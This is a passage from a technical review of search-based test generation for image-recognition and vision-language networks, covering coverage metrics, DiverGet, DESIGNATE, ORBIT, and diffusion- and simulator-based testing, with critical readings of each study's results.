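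TensorFuzz, a tool from Google Brain, also looks for new activity, but it changes pictures only by adding random noise. With 50 seed images, it found 8 disagreements, while the swarm algorithms found 24 to 71. With 100, it found 17 and they found 66 to 136. Both tools made the same number of pictures from each seed, so the effort was comparable. But they differ in their edits as well as their search, and a rotated digit may disrupt a compressed network more than a noisy digit does. A random search with the same nine edits would have separated the two effects, but *DeepEvolution* doesn't include one. It therefore shows that these edits expose errors, but not that the swarm algorithms or the fitness function helped to find them.

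### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore in 2017. The idea comes from software testing, where a test can't reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs. Tests that run more of the code are therefore more likely to find a problem, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains. Nearly every picture runs the same lines of a neural network's code, so Pei and colleagues counted activated neurons instead. The 10,000 MNIST test digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks, which suggested that ordinary test sets leave much of a network's behaviour untested.

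The analogy has a serious weakness. A faulty line of code often gives a wrong result whenever it runs, but a single neuron is neither right nor wrong, because the network's answer depends on thousands of neurons together. A neuron counts as covered once a clear picture of a stop sign has activated it, even if the same neuron contributes to an error in fog.

Coverage can also be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and reports further unusual behaviour after coverage was complete. Pei and colleagues reached at most 83.6% with 10,000 digits, so the same percentage can mean very different things depending on the network and threshold. Another study states its conclusion in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

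The *DeepEvolution* results also suggest that higher coverage doesn't always mean more errors found, although the paper presents them as support for coverage. On MNIST, the bat method reached the highest coverage of the seven algorithms but found about a quarter as many errors as the whale method. On CIFAR-10, it had the second-highest coverage and found the fewest errors. Ben Braiek and Khomh blame the bat method's default settings, which they say explore too little. That may be right, but if so, the coverage scores didn't reflect the limited exploration.

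One reply to these criticisms was to measure activity more finely. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines the main variants, most of which start from the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach.
- **Boundary coverage** counts outputs below or above the range, and **strong activation coverage** counts only those above it.
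- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one picture.

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and the activation threshold is 0.25. Outputs of 0.3 and 1.9 both count as "active". If the range is divided into four sections, these outputs fall into different sections and cover two of the four. An output of 2.4 is outside the range and counts towards boundary coverage.

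Other measures assess neurons together. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one that checks whether changing the sign of one neuron alone changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that calculates six such measures. These measures record in more detail what the tests have exercised, but an image can reach a new section of a neuron's range and still be labelled correctly.

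A better defence of coverage is that it makes the test images more varied, even if it doesn't find the most errors. Haj Yahmed and colleagues give this as their reason for including a coverage fitness in DiverGet, and they compared that fitness directly with one based on the networks' outputs.

### DiverGet and images with hundreds of bands

An ordinary colour picture has three bands: red, green and blue. A *hyperspectral* image has a hundred or more, each covering a narrow range of wavelengths. Different crops and building materials reflect light differently across these bands, so a network can distinguish them even if they look alike. The network usually receives a small block of the image, with all its bands, and classifies the type of ground at the centre.

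Drones and satellites have little memory and power, so engineers compress such networks by *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits. In an 8-bit version, a weight can take only 256 values. If the weights range from −1 to 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. Haj Yahmed and colleagues search for distorted blocks on which the original and the compressed network disagree. A disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. However, the test misses blocks that both networks get wrong in the same way.

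They chose the distortions with two specialists, who had worked on remote sensing images since 1994 and 2015. Most of the distortions have a recognisable physical cause:

| Distortion | What the program does | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Sets all or some pixels of a line, column or region to the block's lowest or highest value | Dead or saturated detectors, lost data |
| Striping | Changes the mean and spread of one line or column | Detectors with unequal sensitivity |
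| Band loss | Replaces a band with the average of its two neighbours | Failed sensor or bad calibration in one band |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Sets scattered pixels to the lowest or highest value | Isolated detector or transmission errors |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random errors across the block or along the bands | Sensor electronics |
| Rotation | Turns the block around its centre | Different flight direction |
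| Zoom | Enlarges or shrinks the block | Different altitude |

Dropout and striping come from the way many of these scanners work. A *push-broom* scanner has a row of detectors across the flight path and records the image one line at a time as it moves forward. Each detector therefore produces one column of the image. If a detector fails, its column is dead, and if it is slightly more sensitive than its neighbours, its column becomes a stripe. *HyperTTA* (2025), which simulates similar distortions, gives the same causes.

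The striping formula is

new value = (σ′/σ) × (x − μ) + μ′,

where μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ are the distorted ones. If these change from 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.45 and 0.12, a pixel of 0.50 becomes 1.2 × 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.57. This is a good model of a detector whose sensitivity and zero point have drifted.

Other choices are less convincing. Averaging the two neighbouring bands imitates how processing software might repair a lost band, rather than the loss itself. Neighbouring bands are usually very similar, so the distortion is mild. The list also omits atmospheric effects, although the paper names them as a cause of damage. *HyperTTA*, by contrast, includes fog whose strength depends on the wavelength.

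The effect of a dead detector also depends on the instrument. DiverGet was tested on two standard scenes, the University of Pavia and the farmland of Salinas in California. AVIRIS, the NASA instrument that recorded Salinas, has a mirror that sweeps from side to side and uses a single detector for each band, so a dead detector removes a whole band rather than a column.

The kinds of distortion in this study are based on physics, but their strengths were set mostly by trial and error using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. The experts recommended the limit of 20 decibels for a valid block, which the paper traces to earlier work on sending compressed images over wireless links. That limit is unrelated to how much a detector's sensitivity actually drifts.

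### What guided the search to disagreements

Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested two networks, SSRN and HybridSN, which were at least 99.79% accurate on the undistorted scenes. They compressed each network to 8 bits in two ways. *Post-training quantization* rounds the finished network, while *quantization-aware training* imitates the rounding during training so the network can adjust to it. The search used either a genetic algorithm or a particle swarm.

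Their main fitness is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two networks' output probabilities Q and R:

J = ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Rᵢ ln(Rᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = (Q + R)/2.

J is zero when the outputs are identical and grows as they move apart, but a larger J doesn't always mean that the networks choose different classes. If, for one block, the original network gives two classes 0.90 and 0.10 and the compressed one gives them 0.60 and 0.40, J is 0.063, though both networks choose the same class. If the outputs for a second block are 0.60 and 0.40 against 0.45 and 0.55, the networks disagree, but J is only 0.011. The search would prefer the first block. A margin like the one used for a single classifier would avoid this.

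The alternative fitness uses k-multisection coverage. It lists the sections that a block activates in each network and rewards blocks for which the two lists have little in common. With this fitness, between 1.0% and 9.8% of all generated blocks revealed a disagreement, depending on the scene and the compression method, compared with between 8.2% and 22.5% for the divergence fitness. The distortions found with the coverage fitness were slightly more varied, with an average distance between parameter lists of 602 instead of 572. These figures give some support to the claim that coverage increases variety, but the coverage fitness found at least 46% fewer disagreements in every case. A novelty score based on the distortion parameters would be a more direct way to get variety, and it doesn't require access to the inside of the network.

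Given the same number of tries, random sampling did much worse than either search algorithm. For SSRN on Pavia with post-training quantization, 1.07% of the random blocks revealed a disagreement, compared with 24.05% of DiverGet's. Most of this gap arose because only 3.75% of the random blocks passed the 20-decibel validity check, while 75.82% of DiverGet's did. Dividing the shares gives similar disagreement rates among valid blocks, about 29% for random sampling and 32% for DiverGet. On Salinas, with the same network and compression, the search made a larger difference among valid blocks, with rates of about 0.9% for random sampling and 7% for DiverGet.

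The search produced surprisingly many valid blocks, given that neither fitness function rewards validity. Perhaps heavily damaged blocks score low because both networks give the same wrong answer. A random sampler that wastes about 96% of its tries is a weak baseline. The ranges were narrow enough for single distortions but far too wide for several at once. Switching on fewer distortions at a time might have made random sampling several times better.

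### The comparison with DiffChaser

DiffChaser, from 2019, also uses a genetic algorithm to find inputs on which a network and its compressed version disagree. It searches over pixel values directly by adding white noise, with a limit on how much each value may change. Haj Yahmed and colleagues adapted it to hyperspectral images and ran both tools for 25 generations with a population of 10. They counted a tool as successful on a block if it found at least one disagreement. The table averages the success rates over both scenes and both kinds of compression.

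| Tool | SSRN | HybridSN | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffChaser | 21.6% | 0.9% | 11.3% |
| DiverGet, genetic algorithm | 40.2% | 14.4% | 27.3% |
| DiverGet, particle swarm | 59.9% | 22.0% | 41.0% |

The paper's summary gives DiverGet's success rate as four times higher than DiffChaser's on average. The particle swarm's rate is roughly that, at 3.6 times DiffChaser's, but the genetic algorithm's is only 2.4 times. The ratio also differs greatly between the networks. On SSRN the particle swarm succeeded 2.8 times as often as DiffChaser, while on HybridSN DiffChaser hardly ever succeeded.

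The two tools also worked under different limits. A dead line can change a few pixels by the full range of brightness and still pass the 20-decibel check, whereas DiffChaser may change each value only a little. The comparison therefore shows that the compressed networks are more vulnerable to scanner faults than to faint noise, but it doesn't show which search is better. DiffChaser was the fastest on SSRN, where it took an average of 7 seconds to find the first disagreement, compared with 36 for the particle swarm and 66 for the genetic algorithm. On HybridSN it was the slowest, at 14 seconds, compared with 7 for the particle swarm and 11 for the genetic algorithm.

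The particle swarm found disagreements for more blocks than the genetic algorithm, but a smaller share of its generated blocks revealed one (14.6% against 20.4%). Haj Yahmed and colleagues think this is because every particle must keep moving, while a genetic algorithm breeds from its best candidates and stays near them. About 80% of the swarm's blocks were valid, compared with about 60% of the genetic algorithm's, the same pattern as in the aircraft study.

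The most useful finding for engineers is that networks compressed with quantization-aware training disagreed with the originals more often than those compressed with simple rounding, although this training is supposed to preserve accuracy better. The paper suggests that the training fits the compressed network closely to clean data, which makes it less robust to distorted data. The Pavia scene, where small patches of roof, road and grass lie close together, also produced more disagreements than the large uniform fields of Salinas.

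### Other work on hyperspectral images

Rania Zaatour and three others from the DiverGet team continued with this kind of image in *Robustness assessment of hyperspectral image CNNs using metamorphic testing* (2023), written with Bouchoucha, Ben Braiek and colleagues. There they studied the robustness of the networks themselves instead of compression. *Towards On-Board Hyperspectral Satellite Image Segmentation* (2021), from the Polish company KP Labs, had already approached the problem by simulating the conditions under which a satellite would record its images. Mzoughi, Khomh and colleagues later used distortions similar to DiverGet's to test segmentation of ordinary pictures.

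Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, distort the training data instead of the test images. They make small changes to the data or to the training settings, train a new network each time, and count how often its answers differ from the original network's. Three of their eleven changes are specific to hyperspectral images: setting a band to zero, swapping bands, and slightly weakening some bands. They attribute the swaps to errors in storing or transmitting the data, and the weakening to scattering and to absorption by gases such as water vapour. Of the seven networks they tested on six scenes, FDSSC and Tri-CNN were the most robust. HybridSN was among the least robust on some scenes, though it was the harder of DiverGet's two networks to fool, so changing the training data evidently measures different weaknesses from changing the test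 images.

Chen and colleagues choose the weakened bands at random, but water vapour always absorbs at the same wavelengths. Researchers usually delete those bands before training a network, which is why the Salinas scene has 204 bands instead of the original 224. Of the remaining bands, a physical model would most weaken those next to the deleted ones, by an amount that depends on the humidity. The search would then need one humidity parameter instead of a separate choice for each band.

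### Vision-language models for underwater robots

Yousaf and colleagues worked with DNV, a company that certifies ships and other industrial systems. They tested two *vision-language models*, networks that relate pictures to text. The models had to recognise waste on the seabed so that a robot could collect it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a description fits a picture. BLIP, from 2022, can also write text about a picture. Both are old by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

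The models had to list the animals, vegetation, man-made objects and trash in each picture. The search could combine six edits in a fixed order: rotation by up to 5°, zoom between 0.7 and 1.3, histogram equalisation, a reduction in resolution of up to 10%, shear, and a sideways shift of up to 3%. It used NSGA-II to minimise the size of the edit and maximise the change in the models' answers.

The size of an edit is the sum of the ratios of each parameter's change to its largest allowed change. A rotation of 3° with a shift of 2% has a size of 3/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.27. For BLIP, changing a category's item count by n adds n/(n + 1) to the second goal, so three extra fish add 0.75. For CLIP, the second goal is the sum of the changes in confidence for the four categories.

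The team chose 30 pictures that BLIP had classified correctly and ran NSGA-II and a random baseline ten times on each. It compared the two by *hypervolume*, the area that a Pareto front covers relative to a fixed reference point. On CLIP, NSGA-II was significantly better for 16 pictures and random search for one, with no significant difference for the other 13. On BLIP, NSGA-II was significantly better for 11 pictures and random search for seven, with no significant difference for the other 12. At the 5% level used, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 tests, so it doesn't explain random search's seven better results on BLIP. The team thinks guidance helps less on BLIP because the model is so easy to fool.

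NSGA-II's advantage was clearest in finding small edits. On BLIP, 75% of its solutions used a single edit, and 93% of those changed the answer. Single edits drawn at random changed it in 38% of cases, and all six together changed it in only 59%. The random baseline was poorly suited to finding small edits because it used each number of edits equally often, so half its tries used four or more.

The definition of failure is more of a problem. Under the loosest definition for CLIP, an edit causes a failure if it changes the confidence for any category by one percentage point, even if the leading category stays the same. With a threshold of five points, none of NSGA-II's single edits counted as a failure, and only 4.6% of its pairs of edits did. For BLIP, any change in a count is a failure, but zooming in can change the correct count. If the picture keeps its size, a zoom of 1.3 cuts off 41%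 of the scene, along with any fish in that part. Zoom alone accounted for 38% of NSGA-II's failures on BLIP, more than any other edit or combination, and the study doesn't report checking how many of these were correct counts for the zoomed picture.

This is the newest of the three studies and has the most specialised application, but its distortions are as general as those of DeepEvolution. A robot that tilts or drifts could cause the small rotations and shifts. However, Yousaf and colleagues name murky water and changing light as the main difficulties, and none of the six edits models either. Histogram equalisation increases contrast, whereas murky water reduces it. The ranges of the edits are judgements about what looks like a small change. The team leaves distortions specific to underwater scenes to future work.

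The fog equation also describes a simple underwater scene if each colour has its own extinction coefficient. Clear seawater removes red light much faster than blue, with coefficients of very roughly 0.35 and 0.03 per metre. After 5 m, about 17% of the red light from a bottle would reach the camera, compared with 86% of the blue. A search could vary the distance and the murkiness of the water within limits measured at the sites where the robot will work. It could keep the small rotations to represent the robot's own movement.

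## Searching through simulators and image generators

A simulator draws each picture from a description of the scene. The search varies parts of this description, such as the positions of the objects and the camera or the brightness of the lamps, and the simulator calculates which surfaces are visible and how the light falls on them. The search can therefore move a pedestrian behind a parked van or show the same street from the next lane. Distorting a photograph, for example by adding fog or blur, cannot make either change because it alters only how the existing view looks.

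The simulator also supplies the correct answer. It placed every object, so it can output a map with the class of every pixel, and nobody has to trace outlines by hand. Many simulators can also output the distance to every point, which is an input to the fog equation.

### Boxes on a conveyor belt

*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2024) describes tests of robot arms that move cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. A camera points down at three boxes, and the detector YOLOv8 estimates the centre and rotation of each one for the arm. Each candidate test in the simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, is a list of ten numbers: two coordinates and a rotation for each box, plus the brightness of the light. The boxes must not overlap or leave the camera's view.

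Whether the arm succeeds is only a yes-or-no result, so the fitness measures the detector's errors instead:

F = 0.5 × (largest position error ÷ 1 cm) + 0.5 × (largest rotation error ÷ 1°).

The team ran a genetic algorithm and random search five times each, with 220 scenes per run. A scene scored 3 if the detector was wrong by at most 2 cm and 4°. A scene was a near failure if the arm succeeded even though the detector was wrong by more than 1 cm or 5°.

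| Arm | Search | Scenes | Failures | Near failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction gripper | Genetic algorithm | 1,082 | 794 | 45 |
| Suction gripper | Random | 1,093 | 532 | 26 |
| Two-finger gripper | Genetic algorithm | 1,084 | 34 | 112 |
| Two-finger gripper | Random | 1,100 | 27 | 33 |

The genetic algorithm found about 50% more failures with the suction gripper. With the two-finger gripper it found 26% more, but a difference of 34 to 27 could easily be chance. The near failures are better evidence that the guidance worked with that gripper too. The search did find scenes that confused the detector, but in 40 of the two-finger gripper's 61 failures, the detector was accurate enough and the arm failed for another reason, such as the open gripper bumping into another box. Testing the detector on pictures alone would have missed these failures. Running the whole arm is slow, however.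 Each scene took about five minutes, so a run of 220 scenes took 17 to 19 hours.

Humeniuk and Reid then trained the detectors further on pictures from the failures and near failures. More than 99% of those scenes now succeeded, which is a weak test because the detectors had just trained on them. The team also collected about 100 real pictures for each arm and scored the detectors on them by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra training raised the score from 0.723 to 0.822 for the two-finger gripper, but only from 0.911 to 0.915 for the suction gripper.

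The engineers blamed the two-finger gripper's lower scores on the real camera's fisheye effect, which bends the outlines of the boxes. The simulated camera had no such effect. They recommended adding it, which requires a model of the lens.

### The inside of a car

BMW wants vision-language models to describe what a camera sees inside a car, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) presents ISU-Test, a tool that tests such models by rendering car interiors from 19 features, including the driver's height, weight and expression, the position of a phone, the direction of a child seat, and the light outside. Rules exclude impossible scenes, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place. The tool also adjusts exposure to the light as one particular car camera does in use.

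In the main test, the model answers twelve multiple-choice questions about each picture. Eight, such as those about the seat belt and the child seat, have a weight of 0.10 each. The other four, such as those about the driver's expression and a cola can, have a weight of 0.05 each. A model that gets the seat belt and the expression wrong scores 0.85. A genetic algorithm searches for scenes that minimise this score and, as a second goal, differ from earlier ones. The table shows the share of scenes that caused a failure, first when any wrong answer counts and then with a score threshold of 0.8.

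| Model | Any error, search | Any error, random | 0.8 threshold, search | 0.8 threshold, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, cheaper version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| Moondream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tenfold higher failure rate that the paper highlights comes from Gemini at the 0.8 threshold. When any error counts as a failure, the search at most doubles the rate. Guidance therefore helped most in finding serious failures, which random scenes rarely cause. All five systems date from 2025, and newer models may fail on other scenes.

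In a second test, the models described the scene freely, and the program compared their text with a template sentence filled in from the scene's settings. This finds errors less reliably, because a correct description can use different words from the template. In the paper's example of a failure, the model wrote that the driver was buckled in, but the explanation lists the seat belt as missing.

To see whether the rendering affected the results, the team recreated 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three volunteers, real objects and a doll for the baby. Three people who had not worked on the tool agreed that all 53 photographs showed the same scenes as the renderings. The cheaper BMW prototype then answered the questions for both versions. In 89% of cases it was either right on both or wrong on both. Most of the disagreements involved luggage behind the front seats, or a black belt on a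 black shirt, which was hard to see in the rendering.

The 89% agreement doesn't establish Sorokin and Friedl's conclusion that failures in simulation largely carry over to real cars, because most of it may come from questions that were easy in both versions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly in each version, and whose errors are independent, would still be right in both or wrong in both 82% of the time. The paper doesn't give the share of simulated errors that recurred in the real car, which would be more informative.

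### DESIGNATE

A network trained on photographs may fail on a simulated image because the asphalt is too smooth or the shadows are too sharp, a failure that would never occur on a real road. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) try to prevent such failures by making the simulator's output look like a photograph before giving it to the network under test. *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published their method, DESIGNATE, in April 2025.

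They use Pix2PixHD, a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. Like the crack emulator, a GAN learns to make pictures that another network can't tell from the training examples. Pix2PixHD learned to turn a map of labels into a matching photograph by training on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 mostly German cities in which people have labelled every pixel.

In the road test, a candidate is the position and direction of a car in AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft. The program evaluates it in four steps:

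1. AirSim outputs a rendered picture and a map of labels for the view from the car.
2. The GAN turns the map into a realistic picture.
3. The network under test, DeepLabV3, labels every pixel of that picture.
4. The program compares these labels with AirSim's map.

The GAN receives only the layout of the scene from the simulator, not the rendered picture, and generates the light, shadows and surfaces.

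The search minimises the intersection over union for cars and a second score, 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the new picture and the most similar one in an archive. To measure this distance, a separate network, ResNet50, turns each picture into a list of features, so a small turn of the camera counts as a small change even though it shifts every pixel. If d is below a threshold, the second score is 2, the worst possible value.

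The first score is also 2 if the picture is irrelevant, meaning that the camera is off the road, the picture contains no cars, or cars fill 40% or more of it. A third rule deals with GAN pictures that don't match their map. DeepLabV3 usually does better on the GAN's picture than on the rendering, so if it scores more than 0.1 higher on the rendering, the GAN has probably left out a car, and the program discards the picture.

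NSGA-II, the multi-objective algorithm that TESTNAV also uses, runs with a population of 12 for 100 generations. A relevant picture enters the archive if it is far enough from every picture already there. If it is too close to an archived picture, it replaces that picture only if the network does worse on the new one. The archive is the final result, and it held an average of 721 pictures per run in the road test.

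The second test concerned Mars. With the European Space Agency, the team had trained DeepLabV3 to recognise rocks, bedrock, sand and soil in photographs from NASA's rovers. The team built its own fairly crude simulator of the Martian surface. Accuracy was averaged over all classes.

### What DESIGNATE found

Attaoui and colleagues ran every method ten times. Three of the baselines are versions of DESIGNATE: one without the similarity score, one that compares pixels instead of features, and one that tests the network on renderings. Another baseline picks simulator settings at random but still uses the GAN. They ran DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of passing and failing inputs, with and without the GAN. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs with a different GAN.

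The table gives the median intersection over union, first on the test pictures (lower is better for the search) and then on real photographs after retraining with those pictures (higher is better). Before retraining, the medians on real photographs were 0.82 for the road and 0.44 for Mars.

| Method | Road, test | Road, retrained | Mars, test | Mars, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | **0.90** | 0.49 | **0.53** |
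| Without similarity score | **0.67** | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| With pixel comparison | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Without GAN | 0.84 | 0.86 | **0.32** | 0.46 |
| Random settings | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with GAN | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.84 | – | – |
| More training, no new pictures | – | 0.84 | – | 0.47 |

DESIGNATE did not find the worst failures in either test, but its road pictures were the most varied. The median distance between two of them was 15.0, compared with 12.8 without the similarity score and 11.0 for random settings. This variety seems to help with retraining, where DESIGNATE ranked first both times. Its gain was larger on the hardest road photographs than at the median. The 5th percentile rose from 0 to 0.34 with DESIGNATE but stayed at 0 with every other method.

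The best evidence that the gap between renderings and photographs matters comes from the Mars experiments. Searching without the GAN produced by far the lowest test score, 0.32, but retraining on those images hardly helped with real photographs, where the median score rose by 0.02 and the average fell by 0.02. Many of the failures apparently came from the crude rendering, so the network learned little from them that applied to real images of Mars.

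The GAN can cause false failures too. DeepLabV3 found no part of any car in at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's road pictures. Attaoui and colleagues note that the GAN tends to leave out distant cars, which its training photographs don't contain. The 0.1 rule would miss such a case if DeepLabV3 also overlooked the tiny car in the rendering, because both scores would be near zero and differ very little. GAN pictures from random settings, which did not have to pass the 0.1 rule, averaged 0.69, while renderings that a search had chosen for being difficult averaged 0.78. The random scenes should have been easier, which suggests that the GAN did not draw every scene accurately.

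The retraining gains are more convincing because the team measured them on real photographs. Retraining on images generated from random settings with the same GAN gave much smaller gains, so most of DESIGNATE's advantage must come from its choice of scenes. However, the GAN, the network and the test photographs all relied on Cityscapes, so the result doesn't show that the network improved for other cities or cameras. The gain on Mars images was uneven. The lower quartile rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, so the network got better at difficult pictures and worse at easy ones.

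### When the simulator has no correct answer

DESIGNATE needs a map of labels both to make its pictures and to score them, and many simulators can't produce one. PANGU, which space companies use to render planets and asteroids, outputs no such labels. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, present a version called ORBIT that replaces the accuracy score with one of four substitutes:

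- **Flipping:** the network labels the picture and its mirror image, and the score is the overlap between the two results after turning one of them round. This is a metamorphic relation.
- **Noise:** the score is the overlap between the results with and without added random noise.
- **Surprise:** the score depends on how much the activity inside the network differs from its activity on the training pictures.
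- **Uncertainty:** the network runs five times with different neurons switched off, and the score depends on how much its answers vary.

The search should maximise the last two, but the printed formulas would make it minimise them. The paper presumably leaves out a conversion.

The team tested the substitutes on the Mars network, keeping the simulator's labels for the final evaluation. Lower test scores again mean worse failures.

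| Score that guides the search | Median on test pictures | Median on real photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | **0.44** | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Correct labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | **0.53** |
| None (random settings) | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Surprisingly, guiding the search by flipping pictures found worse failures than using the correct labels, even though flipping can't detect a rock that the network misses in both the original and the mirror image. Before the search, the team had to train a copy of the network on mirrored pictures, or it would have failed on them because they were unfamiliar. Guiding the search by uncertainty was hardly better than choosing settings at random. For retraining, all four substitutes for the correct labels came within 0.01 of random settings at the median, but they helped more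 on the worst pictures, with 5th percentiles of at least 0.19 compared with 0.11.

These comparisons used Pix2PixHD, which needs labels to make a picture. The team then switched to CycleGAN, which turns the rendering itself into a realistic picture. It learns from unpaired images, here 15,453 renderings and 16,064 rover photographs, by converting each picture to the other style and back and comparing the result with the original. Retraining results were about the same, with medians of 0.50 to 0.51. However, CycleGAN gives less assurance that the content of the scene will stay the same. For example, the search may turn the rover until a small rock comes into view, and CycleGAN may then replace the rock with sand.

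Retraining on ORBIT's images also requires manual labelling, which simulators were supposed to make unnecessary. With Pix2PixHD, ORBIT's archives held between 649 and 865 images on average. Without labels from the simulator, engineers would have to mark the terrain in each one before retraining.

### Searching inside an image generator

A tester can also search the internal coordinates of an image generator instead of using a simulator. An early type of generator, the *variational autoencoder*, has one part that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and another that turns such a list back into a picture. The possible lists make up the *latent space*. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit has 784 values, but a few dozen latent coordinates may be enough to describe it. Changing these coordinates slightly might thicken a stroke or tilt the digit, whereas changing random pixels would only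 add specks.

SINVAD, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo presented in 2020, searched for test images by mutating the latent coordinates of a variational autoencoder instead of pixels or distortion parameters. These coordinates have no fixed meaning and no labelled limits. A path that starts at a clear digit 4 may pass through shapes that people can't read and end at a 9, and the original label stops being correct somewhere along the way.

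Newer tools use more capable generators. Mimicry starts with a picture from StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed photographs, and finds the class that the network under test ranks second for it. It then mixes the picture's latent coordinates with those of a picture from that second class, using a population search to find the mixture that best confuses the network. GIFTbench applies crossover and mutation to the latent coordinates of a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can therefore turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps.

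Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, replace the population search with gradients. Their tool, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its parts. For each test, it generates a picture and calculates a loss from the pixel difference from the first picture and the distance from a chosen wrong answer. It then adjusts the attached copy to reduce the loss and generates the picture again, following a schedule of 2,500 steps. Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA finds 20–100% more relevant failures than Mimicry and GIFTbench in a similar time, on tasks that include recognizing objects and detecting them in street scenes.

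Unlike metaheuristics, HyNeA needs access to the internals of the network under test. Its loss resembles that of an adversarial attack because it favors the smallest pixel change that produces a wrong answer. The diffusion model makes obvious noise less likely, but the tester doesn't get a physical parameter, such as fog density or exposure time, that explains the failure.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) solves that problem by searching over words. An expert first writes a tree of features, in which "vehicle in front", for example, branches into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue. The program prompts an image-editing model to change one feature in a picture and leave the rest alone. It then checks a rule, such as that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A vision-language model describes how the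 failing pictures differ from their originals, and the next round explores the branches that appear most often in those descriptions.

In the driving test, changing the vehicle ahead to blue, green or teal made the network break this rule, although teal was not in the original tree. Changing it to a truck caused more failures than changing it to any other type of vehicle. These results are easier to act on than a point in latent space. But a colour may come up often only because the editing model tends to use it, so the later rounds, which test each colour separately, are stronger evidence.

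### Realistic pictures that break the laws of optics

An image generator is trained to make pictures that resemble its training photographs. Its pictures usually have convincing surfaces and colours, and often the typical noise of the cameras that took those photographs. But training includes no check that all the shadows point away from the sun, that fog thickens with distance, or that motion blur fits the exposure. The generator learns many of these regularities because real photographs follow them, but it can break any of them. It also learns least about conditions that are rare in its training photographs, which are often the ones a tester cares about.

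In SeFaR's Mars test, for example, one of the changes that made the network miss big rocks was a dust storm, which the rover photographs did not include. The editing model drew what a dust storm might look like, but the visibility in the picture is unknown, so an engineer can't tell whether the storm is a common one or so thick that no camera could see the rocks.

Editing models may also alter the scene. Sorokin and Friedl tried several, including Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1, to make their car interiors more realistic. Some edits moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side, so the simulator's labels no longer matched the images. A simpler method, which transfers only the colours and textures of a real photograph, kept the scenes usable and raised agreement with the real car by 2.6%.

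A tester could instead use the simulator to set the layout and distances, a GAN to generate the surfaces, and a physical model to add the weather and camera faults last. The fog equation could then use exact distances, and the candidate would need only a few extra numbers, such as visibility and exposure time. None of the studies above tried this. The GAN would still have to draw every object where the map puts it, and the light in its image would have to suit the weather, because fog would look wrong on a street with hard midday shadows.

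## Checking that the generated images are valid

A search for failures collects images on which the network's answer differs from the seed image's label. The distortion may have changed what an image shows, so that the network is right and the old label is wrong, but testers usually count such an image as a network error. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images and changes the correct label of 20 of them. If the network classifies those 20 correctly and misclassifies 1% of the other 980, the tester sees about 30 failures, of which only ten are real. With a better network, the share of real failures is even smaller because there are fewer of them to find. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which generated failures were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good.

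### Why closeness is not realism

The cheapest check compares each image with its seed. For a grey picture of n pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the mean squared error and the peak signal-to-noise ratio are

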